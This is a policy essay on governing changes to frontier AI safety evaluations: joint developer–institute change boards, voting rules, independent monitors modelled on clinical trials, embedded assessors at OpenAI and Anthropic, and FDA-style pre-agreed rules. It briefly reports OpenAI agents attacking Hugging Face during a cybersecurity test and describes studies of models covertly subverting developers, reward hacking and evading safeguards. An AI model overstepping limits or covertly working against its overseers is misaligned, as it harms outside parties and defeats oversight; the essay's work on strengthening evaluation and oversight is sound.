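A joint board can't have a chair like NASA's, because nobody has authority over both the developer and the institute. NASA's rule for interfaces, the points where one product connects to another, is a more useful model. Under that rule, every party affected by a change to an external interface, or by a change that affects one, must approve it. This implies that a team can decide on changes within its own part without asking the others.

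Taken literally, that rule would give the developer a vote on almost everything, since nearly any change to the tests can alter the score and therefore the launch. The main objection to joint boards is that an institute's measurement is no longer independent if the developer must approve its scoring rule, and readers of its report can't tell which tests the developer talked it out of. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and adjust the scope as problems emerge. They would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence on the conclusions.

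The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts part of this argument. It describes open-ended assessments in which assessors develop and choose their own methods, and notes that testing agreed in advance might miss weaknesses that adversarial testers would find.

Supporters of a joint board can reply that the developer's vote need not extend to test methods and can cover only access to its systems, the safety of the test runs and the version of the model. The developer has a strong claim to a say in these matters because only it can supply a checkpoint, and it would suffer if someone stole a version without safeguards. The institute should also need the developer's consent to change what the developer must do if the model reaches a given score, because that is the developer's own promise.

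The table shows how a joint plan could divide the decisions. All of it is a proposal.

| Matter | Who decides | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, prompts, harness and scoring | Institute alone | It hears the developer first if the change is material |
| Conclusions, including whether old results apply to a new checkpoint | Institute alone | The developer may correct factual errors |
| Further training of the model, and whether and when to release it | Developer alone | It tells the institute at once, because tests may need repeating |
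| Which checkpoint the institute tests | Both | The developer must supply it, and the institute must have time to test it |
| Safeguards on or off, and access to the model's written reasoning | Both | Access exposes the developer's secrets and limits what the institute can find |
| Tools, networks and real systems within the model's reach | Both | An accident could harm either side or outsiders |
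| What the developer must do at a given score | Both | The developer made the promise and the institute relied on it |
| Identical replacement hardware, corrected spelling | Whoever makes the change | The other side needs only notice, through the change log |

Under this division, the institute controls the measurement but can't change its consequences alone. Suppose that a model scores 46% with the agreed token budget, and that the developer must add safeguards if the score is above 50%. The institute then decides that the budget was too small, raises it and gets 55%. The institute would report both scores and explain why it trusts the higher one. The developer's obligation would still depend on the 46% score unless both sides agreed to apply the 50% threshold to the new budget or to set a different threshold.

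Letting the developer refuse a change protects it from being held to a threshold that no longer means what it did when the developer signed the plan. But it also lets the developer rely on a score that both sides may know is too low. The institute's report would at least disclose this. If the old score came from a plain error, such as a grader that rejected correct answers, the developer would find it hard to defend refusing the correction.

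The developer could also use its vote on access to influence the methods. An institute may decide to allow 100 million tokens per attempt, but it may need the developer's servers to generate them. If the developer refuses, citing the load on its systems, it in effect vetoes the test. The plan could require the developer to give a specific reason and offer the closest access it can accept. The institute would then state in its conclusions what it could not test.

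The institute also has less freedom over methods when it is replicating the developer's tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors re-running a developer's evaluation, sometimes with identical prompts and scoring, to see whether the result holds. An institute that changes the method is no longer replicating the test, so it should either ask the developer first or present the altered runs as a separate test of its own.

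### Members, quorum and follow-up

A joint board could have three members from each side: a test lead, a security officer and someone senior enough to commit the organisation. The developer's senior member should be able to supply another checkpoint or move the launch date. Otherwise the board will approve changes that nobody can deliver. That person will often want to launch on time, but it is better for them to argue for this at the meeting, where the change log records it, than in a phone call afterwards. The coordinator who checks the request forms could also serve as the board's non-voting secretary.

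The quorum could be one voting member from each side, plus both security officers if the change affects the level of danger. Members could appoint proxies with full power to decide, as at DCMA, so that work doesn't stop during holidays. Because either side could block a decision by staying away, the quorum should apply only to matters that need both sides. The institute could change its own methods without a quorum once the developer has had a chance to comment.

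Before a meeting, one technical person from each side would jointly write a note on the change's likely effects, including any points on which they disagree. If the proposed change were a larger token budget, the note might give the board a choice between rerunning every cyber task and rerunning a random third of them, with a less certain result. DCMA allows 48 hours for reading papers, which would take up a fifth of a ten-day testing window, so a joint board would need short papers and members who can read them quickly.

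Someone other than the person who made the change would then check it against the board's decision. If the board had approved a larger budget, the run records would show whether the model received it. A new checkpoint is harder to check, because the institute usually reaches the model over a network and can't inspect the files. The developer's security officer could confirm that the model answering the institute's requests is the one the board approved. An institute that didn't want to rely on the officer would need someone else with inside access, such as an independent monitor.

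### Who gains from delay

Members of a joint board may disagree even about matters that both sides must decide. The voting rule then determines whether either side can get its way by waiting. All three rules compared here are proposals.

When changes need unanimous approval, the side that prefers the current plan gains from delay. Suppose that at the end of day four of a testing window of ten working days, the institute asks for a version of the model without safeguards because refusals are spoiling its tests. The new runs would take four of the six remaining days, which leaves two days to decide. If the developer spends three days considering the request, there is no longer time to complete the runs, so the request fails even though the developer never voted against it.

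The institute can stall too, but it gains less by doing so. If it delays a developer's request to replace the checkpoint, the developer can launch the newer version anyway, leaving the institute with results for a model that nobody will use. Because present arrangements are voluntary, requiring unanimity mostly favours the developer. The institute would have more leverage if the law made release depend on its conclusion, because each day of delay would then cost the developer money.

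A neutral chair with a casting vote could make stalling less useful by calling a vote. But the chair would depend on facts that only one side holds. That side could still delay the decision by explaining those facts late or badly, unless the chair could rule against it for withholding information.

Such a chair may also be hard to find. The person would need technical knowledge, permission to see both sides' secrets, no stake in the outcome and both sides' approval. Because the developer can withdraw, a chair who wanted the arrangement to survive might compromise on every disagreement or favour the developer.

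With a limited veto, the institute's request goes ahead unless the developer objects on security or legal grounds. The developer therefore gains from delay only while someone examines its objection, but legal review can easily take a week. To limit this delay, the developer should have to name the harm or the law in writing and propose a version of the change that it could accept. The institute could also gain by ignoring the developer's requests, such as a complaint about a faulty task, so it should have to answer them in writing.

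The limited veto seems best for changes to access and for changes that affect the dangers of testing, where a developer should refuse only for reasons that others can check. The institute should also be able to refuse on safety grounds. Unanimity is still right for changes to the developer's obligations or the choice of checkpoint, even though it gives an advantage to whichever side delays. A neutral chair is probably worth the trouble only where both sides already trust the same person. All three rules would need deadlines and a way to resolve deadlocks.

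### Evidence from software teams

The most relevant evidence on boards comes from ordinary software development. DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations build and run software, surveyed almost 1,000 people for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). It grouped teams into low, medium, high and elite performers using four measures: how often they release software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes cause a failure.

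DORA found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an external body, such as a change advisory board, or a senior manager to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

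DORA also tested whether more approvals might do harm by slowing a team down, so that it saves up its changes and releases them in larger, riskier batches. The survey data supported this explanation. An evaluation board that met once a week could cause the same problem, because testers would bring several changes at once and nobody could tell which one had changed the score.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, an earlier and larger survey with more than 9,200 responses, found similar results. External approval was associated with much slower delivery, had no effect on the time to restore service, and reduced failed changes only negligibly. The 2019 report makes this slightly less clear, because its sentence about earlier research, read literally, links heavy approval to fewer failures.

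Forsgren, Humble and Kim make the strongest claim in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, where they call external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). That conclusion is too strong to draw from correlations. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Poor performance may therefore lead to boards as well as result from them, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects.

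Part of the 2019 result also follows from how DORA measured performance. Elite teams get a finished change to users in less than a day. A team that waits for a weekly board can't do that, even if the board decides well. The finding on failed changes doesn't have this problem, but it relies on respondents' own estimates. DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and their contacts, and acknowledges that the sample probably covers only organisations familiar with DevOps, a movement that favours light approval.

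For *Implementing technology change*, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA suggested that many boards might be doing "flight control", which presumably means coordinating changes more than questioning them.

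The FCA's figures don't prove that the boards were useless, because major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without a board. A high approval rate could mean that members weren't reading the papers, or that staff had fixed or dropped weak proposals before the meeting. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements were over a year old had proportionately fewer incidents. This too is only a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that formal control is always harmful.

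Safety tests differ from software releases in ways that limit how far this evidence applies to them. Users usually notice when a software change fails, and the team can often reverse it, but a bad change to an evaluation plan may remove a warning without anyone noticing. Software reviewers also mostly work for the same employer as the author of the change, whereas a joint board exists because its members work for different organisations. Neither the surveys nor the FCA measured how well a board protects one organisation from another.

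The findings on speed still matter a great deal because testing windows are short. The findings on failures are a good reason not to rely on a board to catch technical mistakes. People who work with the tests every day are more likely to notice a broken grader than a board of six senior people.

### Two deciders, with the board in reserve

A lighter arrangement would still require both sides to agree but would avoid most of the meetings. Each side would name one decider and a deputy, and the full board would meet only for contested changes. This is again a proposal, though it has precedents. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague other than the author approve each change during development. It keeps boards for coordination and for higher-level trade-offs, such as between speed and business risk, and warns against putting every change through the same process.

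NASA requires its software projects to define levels of control and to name who can authorise changes. It notes that several levels can reduce the time and effort each request takes. At DCMA, a manager authorises or rejects ordinary changes and takes riskier ones to the board. A change that affects half or more of the agency's operations also needs approval from a board that serves several defence organisations.

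In a joint evaluation, a material request would go to both deciders at once. If the change concerned the institute's methods, the institute's decider would hear from the developer's decider and then rule. If the change needed approval from both, they would either sign the same text or each write a few lines on why they disagreed. The board would receive those lines with the technical note, so it could start with the disagreement. Deciders should not rule on requests they filed themselves, which is one reason to have deputies.

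Most of the saving comes from scheduling. If each person has an 80% chance of being free on a given day, independently of the others, all six board members would be free on about 26% of days, and both deciders on 64%. Deciders can also approve a change in writing without meeting.

Two deciders who work together every day may become too accommodating, especially if calling the board feels like a failure. The board could guard against this by reading a random sample of their agreed decisions each week. The coordinator could also count how many requests the deciders amended or rejected, and how many the proposers withdrew. If the deciders have approved thirty requests in a row unchanged, the board should ask to see the documents for those requests.

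The coordinator should also record how long each request waited, as DORA advises software teams. If contested requests took four days and uncontested ones two hours, an institute might start dropping reasonable requests to avoid the board. The board would then seem to have little to do, even though the developer was getting its way without review.

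## Independent monitors

Everyone on a joint change board works for either the developer or the testing institute, and most of them will have heard something about the model's scores by the time a change request arrives. An independent monitor belongs to neither side, and the two sides can agree beforehand which results it sees. Clinical trials have used such monitors for decades, following the rule that people who can change the plan should not see the results as they come in. The same rule could be valuable in AI evaluation.

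### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

In a typical trial of a new drug, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. Someone has to check during the trial whether the drug is harming people. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, can't do this without learning how its drug is performing, so it appoints a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described how such committees should work in guidance issued to sponsors in 2006.

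The committee works under a charter, which it and the sponsor should agree on before anyone compares the treatments. The charter covers the committee's members and their conflicts of interest, the meeting schedule, who receives which reports, and the statistical guidelines for recommending that the trial stop early.

Meetings usually have an open session and a closed one. The sponsor's staff and the lead investigators can attend the open session, which covers topics such as recruitment and missing data without separating the figures by treatment. In the closed session, the committee compares the treatment groups with the help of the statistician who prepared the figures. This statistician should have no other role in running the trial. The trial's main statistician would have to help with any change to the plan, and should do so without knowing the results.

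The committee then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop, and the sponsor decides.

This separation lets a sponsor change its plan without raising suspicion. Suppose a study published halfway through a trial suggests counting deaths over two years instead of one. A sponsor that has seen no comparison between the treatments can make the change, and readers can trust the result as much as before. If the sponsor already knew that its drug did better in the second year, nobody could tell whether it was reacting to the new study or to its own data. Similarly, the tester in the earlier example could not have picked the most convenient of five repairs without seeing the scores.

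The committee has seen the results, so it is poorly suited to design changes. Even a short recommendation can reveal something about the results. For example, if the committee asks for more patients, the sponsor may guess that the drug is working less well than hoped.

Outsiders can rarely judge how well a committee has done its job, because its most important discussions stay confidential. But disclosing interim results can undermine a trial, as happened with the weight-loss drug Contrave. In 2015 the drug's maker, Orexigen, published interim results from a trial of about 8,900 patients, after a quarter of the planned number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths had occurred. The rate of these events was 41% lower among patients on the drug. By the time half the planned number had occurred, the difference was only 12%, which could easily have been chance, according to a 2016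 report in *JAMA*. The trial ended early because of the disclosure, so it never settled how the drug affects the heart.

An institute that has scored 30 of its 80 tasks is in a similar position. The score may still move a lot, and anyone who has seen it may start to favour changes to the plan that suit it.

### Whether the separation carries over

The sponsor of a drug trial can leave the results unread as they build up in a database, but a testing institute's staff run the AI model themselves and have to read the run records to find broken tasks. The developer may also have tested the same checkpoint.

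AI evaluations also leave much less time for review. A data monitoring committee may meet every few months, while a whole testing window may last ten working days. But an AI evaluation has less need of a committee to look out for harm, because testers can watch the runs and stop a dangerous one themselves. The main benefit of a committee would be that readers could trust the changes more.

There seem to be two ways to create the separation. The institute could divide its own staff, or the two sides could add a third body. Both designs below are proposals, and the numbers in them are invented.

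### Dividing the institute's staff

The institute could split its staff into a run team and a plan team. The run team would operate the model, read the records and look for faults. The plan team would decide on changes to the tests without seeing any scores or run records. A results keeper, much like the independent statistician in a clinical trial, would pass material between the teams after removing anything that showed how the model had performed.

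In the earlier example, reviewers found the twelve contaminated tasks by searching only the solved ones. Under this design, the keeper would add twelve tasks chosen at random from the 57 failures, shuffle all 24 and send them to the plan team. The team would get the same kind of evidence about each task, such as when and where its answer appeared online. If the team rejected eight of the suspect tasks and three of the twelve failures, the keeper would have to send it the other 45 failures too, because about eleven of them would probably have the same fault.

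Some faults cannot be disguised this way. Reward hacking, for example, only matters in a run that scored as a success, so whoever judges the run will know that the model passed. The keeper can still hide the total score and whether the ruling would move it across a threshold.

The plan team could also learn a lot about scores from the timing of requests. If the run team asks for a larger token budget only when a score is just below a threshold, the plan team will soon work out that such a request means a near miss. The run team could prevent this by sending a list of suspected faults at the same time every day, even when the list is empty.

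The main drawback is the number of staff required. If six people work on an evaluation, and two form the plan team and one keeps the results, only three are left to run the tests and read the records. A large institute could share one plan team among several evaluations, but an organisation with three testers could hardly divide the work this way.

Secrecy is less of a problem, since the developer has already agreed to let the institute's staff handle its material. But the developer and anyone who reads the report have to trust that the two teams don't talk to each other. The developer would also need to separate its own staff, so that whoever votes on its behalf doesn't know its internal test results. This is hard to arrange if that person is also planning the launch.

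### Adding a third body

As in clinical trials, an independent body could see the results while the people who decide on changes, at both the developer and the institute, do not. This would be awkward in a short test because the institute's test lead, who understands the tasks best, would have to work without the scores.

It is probably easier to keep the scores from the monitor than from everyone else. The monitor would judge each request for a change without knowing the scores, so they couldn't influence its opinion. This reverses the arrangement in clinical trials, where the monitor sees results that are withheld from the people running the trial.

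The coordinator would remove from the request form any mention of scores or of which results the proposer had seen. The monitor would write down whether it considered the change justified, and only then look at the results. It could then check whether the proposer had searched one-sidedly, for example by looking for faults only among solved tasks. The monitor could revise its opinion, but both versions would go into the change log.

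Like a data monitoring committee, the monitor should make recommendations and leave the decisions to the institute or developer. If it could overrule the institute on test methods, it would weaken the institute's independence just as a developer's vote would. A developer would also fight harder over the appointment of a monitor that could make decisions. But if the institute or developer rejects a recommendation, it should have to explain why in writing, because otherwise the monitor would be easy to ignore.

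Using a third body takes more staff time than dividing the institute's staff. Three members who each spent half their time on a ten-day test would use 15 working days, or 120 a year for eight models. They would need to understand both the tests and the model, and few people do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on outsiders who work inside AI companies, points out that few organisations are qualified for such work and that they may have to take staff off pre-release testing to do it. If METR lent someone to monitor UK AISI's tests, it would have fewer people for its own tests.

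The monitor would also have access to both sides' secrets. Charnock and colleagues list what a developer may have to arrange for outsiders on its premises, including vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorts. The monitor's members would also need government clearance if the tests drew on classified knowledge. These steps are unlikely to fit into a ten-day window, so the two sides would have to appoint and clear a standing monitor before the model arrived.

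A developer may also worry that a monitor will learn its methods and then go to work for a competitor. A waiting period before monitors could take such a job would help. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have examined. But a waiting period would also deter some of the few people with the right skills.

Given these drawbacks, the third body seems worth using only for changes that could affect whether a result crosses a threshold. For other changes to the tests, an institute with enough staff could rely on its own plan team.

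### The METR and Redwood visit to OpenAI

None of the arrangements that developers have announced puts an outside monitor in charge of reviewing changes to another institute's plan. The closest are embedded assessments, in which outside assessors produce their own findings and so see the results, unlike a sponsor in a clinical trial. But these assessors have the inside access a monitor would need, and their agreements with developers have to cover who sets the scope of the work and who can change it.

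METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. It was a one-off pilot of fixed length, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

An investigation at OpenAI that summer shows how the scope of such work can change. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, study the agents' behaviour on its premises. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation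 and the fixes it planned.

The investigators were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first report, they questioned how the company had compiled the data it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back for two days to clarify this and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for another two days and gave them a fuller set of run records.

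In effect, the investigators made two written requests and OpenAI granted both. The extra time improved their findings. For example, they had thought a label in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. But each extension depended on an invitation from OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

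METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues write that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls they made while drafting and editing the report, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A monitor that needed both sides' consent to be reappointed would probably feel the same pressure.

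### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. It is building three tiers of evaluators, and the higher tiers get more access and more freedom to publish.

Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

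Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

METR has enough access that many changes of direction shouldn't need a formal request. If a record makes METR's team suspicious, they can ask the engineer who wrote it. SecureBio would need Anthropic to widen the review. Anthropic also decides who gets more access, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more after the current review.

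The limits on METR could still hinder some evaluations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators measure the effect of changes in a model's architecture on how easily others can monitor its reasoning. METR could test the models before and after such a change, but it might struggle to explain a difference without knowing what Anthropic had changed. It would then have to ask Anthropic for an exception to the limits.

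Anthropic has named four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, financial and operational independence from the developer, enough access, and freedom to publish. It compares the scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Reuters reports that experts have raised concerns about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

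### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the announcement, and ITPro summarises what each assessor will examine. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) focuses on the agreements' limits.

| Assessor | What it will examine | How far it controls the scope |
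|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, resources and safety arrangements |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Tests four stated claims in two stages; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
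| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Sees only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, for debugging and alignment | Works mainly for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement comes closest to the division proposed earlier, in which the institute decides on methods and both sides decide on access. METR can drop an unproductive search and design a different experiment without asking OpenAI. But if it suspected that a behaviour had begun in an earlier training run, it would need OpenAI's agreement to examine that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators, ideally, to have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying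 similar questions.

Apollo's work looks more like a conventional evaluation plan. Its team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has listed what it will provide for the first stage, including selected checkpoints, training data and records of flagged behaviour. Between stages would be a good time to renegotiate access, because Apollo will know by then what access it lacked.

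### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its employees they can speak to. It also criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each organisation. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics make similar points. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but he argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

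In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

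OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company has also long described its outside testing as open-ended, with each team free to apply its own methods.

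Some of the limits are reasonable. Charnock and colleagues accept that people working on site will come across trade secrets by accident, and they suggest restricting access to what the assessment needs. They also think excluding every evaluator with past ties to a developer would be impractical, because few people have the expertise.

The approved list of employees seems harder to defend than the limits on data. If OpenAI refuses a request for data, the assessor can report the refusal, but it may never learn about a worried engineer whom OpenAI left off the list. The assessor can request other names, but this helps only if it already knows whom to request. Reuters reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would partly solve this problem.

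### Rules for widening an assessment

Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer and evaluator agree the terms before an embedded assessment starts, including a process for requesting more access. The developer would grant any request for relevant information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. Under these terms, the investigators at OpenAI in the summer would have been entitled to the fuller records unless OpenAI could justify withholding them. However, considering each request could slow the assessment, and the two sides could disagree about whether the evaluator needs what it requests.

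The length of an assessment also affects how easily its plan can change. With a fixed period, staff on both sides can plan their time, but evaluators may ignore a surprising finding because they have no time to pursue it. A flexible assessment would continue until evaluators had met criteria set at the start, such as completing certain tests. The two sides could then disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient, so the paper suggests setting a maximum length or requiring both to agree to any extension.

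The authors prefer that evaluators have a continuous presence at the developer, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear plant. Evaluators could then start a targeted investigation when something changed. Where this isn't feasible, the authors suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after events such as a large increase in ability or a change in what agents are permitted to do. Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so evaluators would depend on the developer to report them.

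Evaluators who stay for a long time may grow too close to the people they are assessing. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings periodically. This resembles dividing an institute's staff, but it aims to limit the influence of personal relationships rather than of early results. Rotating the evaluators would also help, but each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

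### Using embedded assessors as monitors

Another proposal is for embedded assessors to help with a different institute's evaluation plan, which could solve a problem that a joint board can't easily handle. For example, METR's team at Anthropic might be able to confirm that UK AISI has the agreed checkpoint. The team could also check whether training records support a claim that a new checkpoint is almost the same as the old one, and tell UK AISI the result without revealing the records' contents.

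This would take little extra work, because METR's staff already have the computers and permissions, and only a few facts would pass between the organisations. Anthropic would still have to let METR share its answer. METR would be less suitable for judging whether a change was justified, since its staff may have seen Anthropic's own results for the same model. The two sides would still need someone who hadn't seen the scores to make that judgement.

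## Decision rules agreed before testing

With a pre-agreed decision rule, the developer and the testing institute judge possible changes before testing starts, when neither side knows which answer would suit it. By contrast, change boards and independent monitors consider a change only after someone has asked for it, and by then at least some of the people involved know part of the results. A rule also takes up little of the testing window, but both sides have to predict what will go wrong.

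### The parts of a rule

A workable rule probably needs six parts: a trigger, a measurement, a response, a permitted range, an expiry, and a named person who confirms that the trigger was met. This list and the following example are proposals.

Suppose both sides worry that the model will refuse so many tasks that its score means little. The trigger could be that it refuses more than 10% of the cyber tasks. For the measurement, two testers would read 100 randomly chosen runs and count the refusals, using a written definition. The response would be for the developer to supply a version without safeguards within one working day.

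The permitted range limits how far the response can go. Here, it might restrict the unsafeguarded version to the cyber tasks, on the institute's closed network, for five days. Anything more would require a change request.

A rule also needs an expiry condition because the assumptions behind it can fail. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The refusal rule assumes a particular set of safeguards, so it should lapse if the developer replaces them.

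The person who confirms the trigger should only have to answer a factual question, such as whether the testers counted more than ten refusals. If that person has to decide whether refusals are "excessive", they are in effect making a judgment that a board would otherwise make. The coordinator could confirm most triggers, but someone with inside access has to confirm facts internal to the company, such as what training a checkpoint has had.

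### Device changes approved in advance

American medical device regulation has a well-developed version of this idea. A company that sells AI software for reading medical scans will want to retrain it as new scans come in. Normally it must make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get a list of future changes approved along with the device. It can then make those changes without a new submission.

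The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. One part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Accepting images from another make of scanner could qualify. The company must also explain whether software or people will make the change, whether every device will get it, and how often.

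The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how users will learn about the update. It can name triggers for retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data, and it must fix the acceptance criteria in advance. The tests should compare the modified device with both the last version and the original, which makes a series of small losses easier to notice. A table links each change to the methods that apply to it.

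In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another, and then the effect of making them all.

If a modified device misses its acceptance criteria, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If the company makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or doesn't follow the agreed method, it will probably need a new submission, and selling the device without one can be illegal. Changing the plan itself generally needs FDA approval too. The FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts.

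Much of this would suit an evaluation plan, especially the short list of specific changes and the link between each change and its test. But the consequence of failure would have to differ. When a change to a medical device fails its test, patients keep the older version, which the FDA has already reviewed. An AI developer, however, may still intend to release a new checkpoint after it fails a comparison with the old one. Failure should therefore lead to more testing, because relying on the old results would leave the released model largely untested.

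The FDA also has legal authority to approve a company's plan and to act against the company if it ignores the plan, whereas a testing institute under a voluntary agreement can only report that the developer broke the rule.

### A trial design that neither side may change alone

The special protocol assessment, another FDA procedure, mostly prevents changes, whereas a predetermined change control plan allows them. Before a drug trial begins, the company asks the FDA to review the design, and the FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If they agree, they put it in writing. The company can then spend years on the trial with some confidence that the FDA won't object to the design afterwards.

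Once the trial has started, the law allows the agreement to change only if both sides agree in writing or the director of the responsible FDA division decides that someone has since identified "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug".

The FDA's 2018 guidance on these agreements gives examples of such an issue. New data may cast doubt on whether the outcome the trial measures matters to patients, a safety problem may emerge with the drug or others like it, or doctors may change how they diagnose the disease. The FDA may also find that the company gave it false information. Before withdrawing an agreement, the division director must give the company the reasons in writing and offer a meeting. The company gets another chance to meet after the decision and can then appeal.

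The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1% of them. One withdrawal caused a long dispute.

Amarin, a drug company, had such an agreement for a trial called ANCHOR. Its drug Vascepa lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and already had approval for patients with very high levels. ANCHOR tested it in patients with moderately high levels who were also taking statins. In 2011 Amarin announced that the trial had succeeded on its main measure, the change in triglycerides.

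Meanwhile, trials of other drugs weakened the case for that measure. Fibrates and niacin also alter blood fats, but three large trials had failed to show that they protected the hearts of patients already taking statins. In October 2013 an FDA advisory panel accepted that Vascepa had a real effect on triglycerides, though one that was hard to measure precisely, but doubted that patients would benefit much. It voted 9–2 to wait for a larger trial that counted heart attacks and similar events, the medical journal NEJM (2013) reported.

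The FDA withdrew the agreement later that month. According to a company statement carried by BioPharmaWatch, the agency cited those outside trials as the substantial scientific issue. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reports that the agency no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to show reduced heart risk for these patients. BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update* reports that the FDA's Office of New Drugs rejected Amarin's appeal.

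Amarin had a legitimate grievance, because it had run the agreed trial, ANCHOR, and got the agreed result, and then the FDA changed its mind about what that result meant. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* attributes the public scrutiny that followed largely to the trial being complete and positive. But keeping the agreement would have meant approving a use of the drug based on a measure the FDA no longer trusted. The FDA reinterpreted ANCHOR because of new evidence from other drugs' trials, not because it disliked the result.

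An evaluation plan could borrow that distinction. Under a proposed withdrawal clause, either side could ask to suspend a rule if new evidence undermined it, provided the evidence didn't depend on the current model's scores. For example, a plan might treat a low score on laboratory tasks as reassuring because experts think novices need those skills. If another group then showed that novices could buy the finished material, a low score would no longer be reassuring. An argument raised only after the model failed would go through the ordinary process for material changes.

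### Three sample rules

The rules in the table are proposals for a frontier model's evaluation plan, and their numbers are invented. Anchor tasks are tasks that the institute sets aside for comparing checkpoints.

| Part | New checkpoint | Broken task | Score still rising at the budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|
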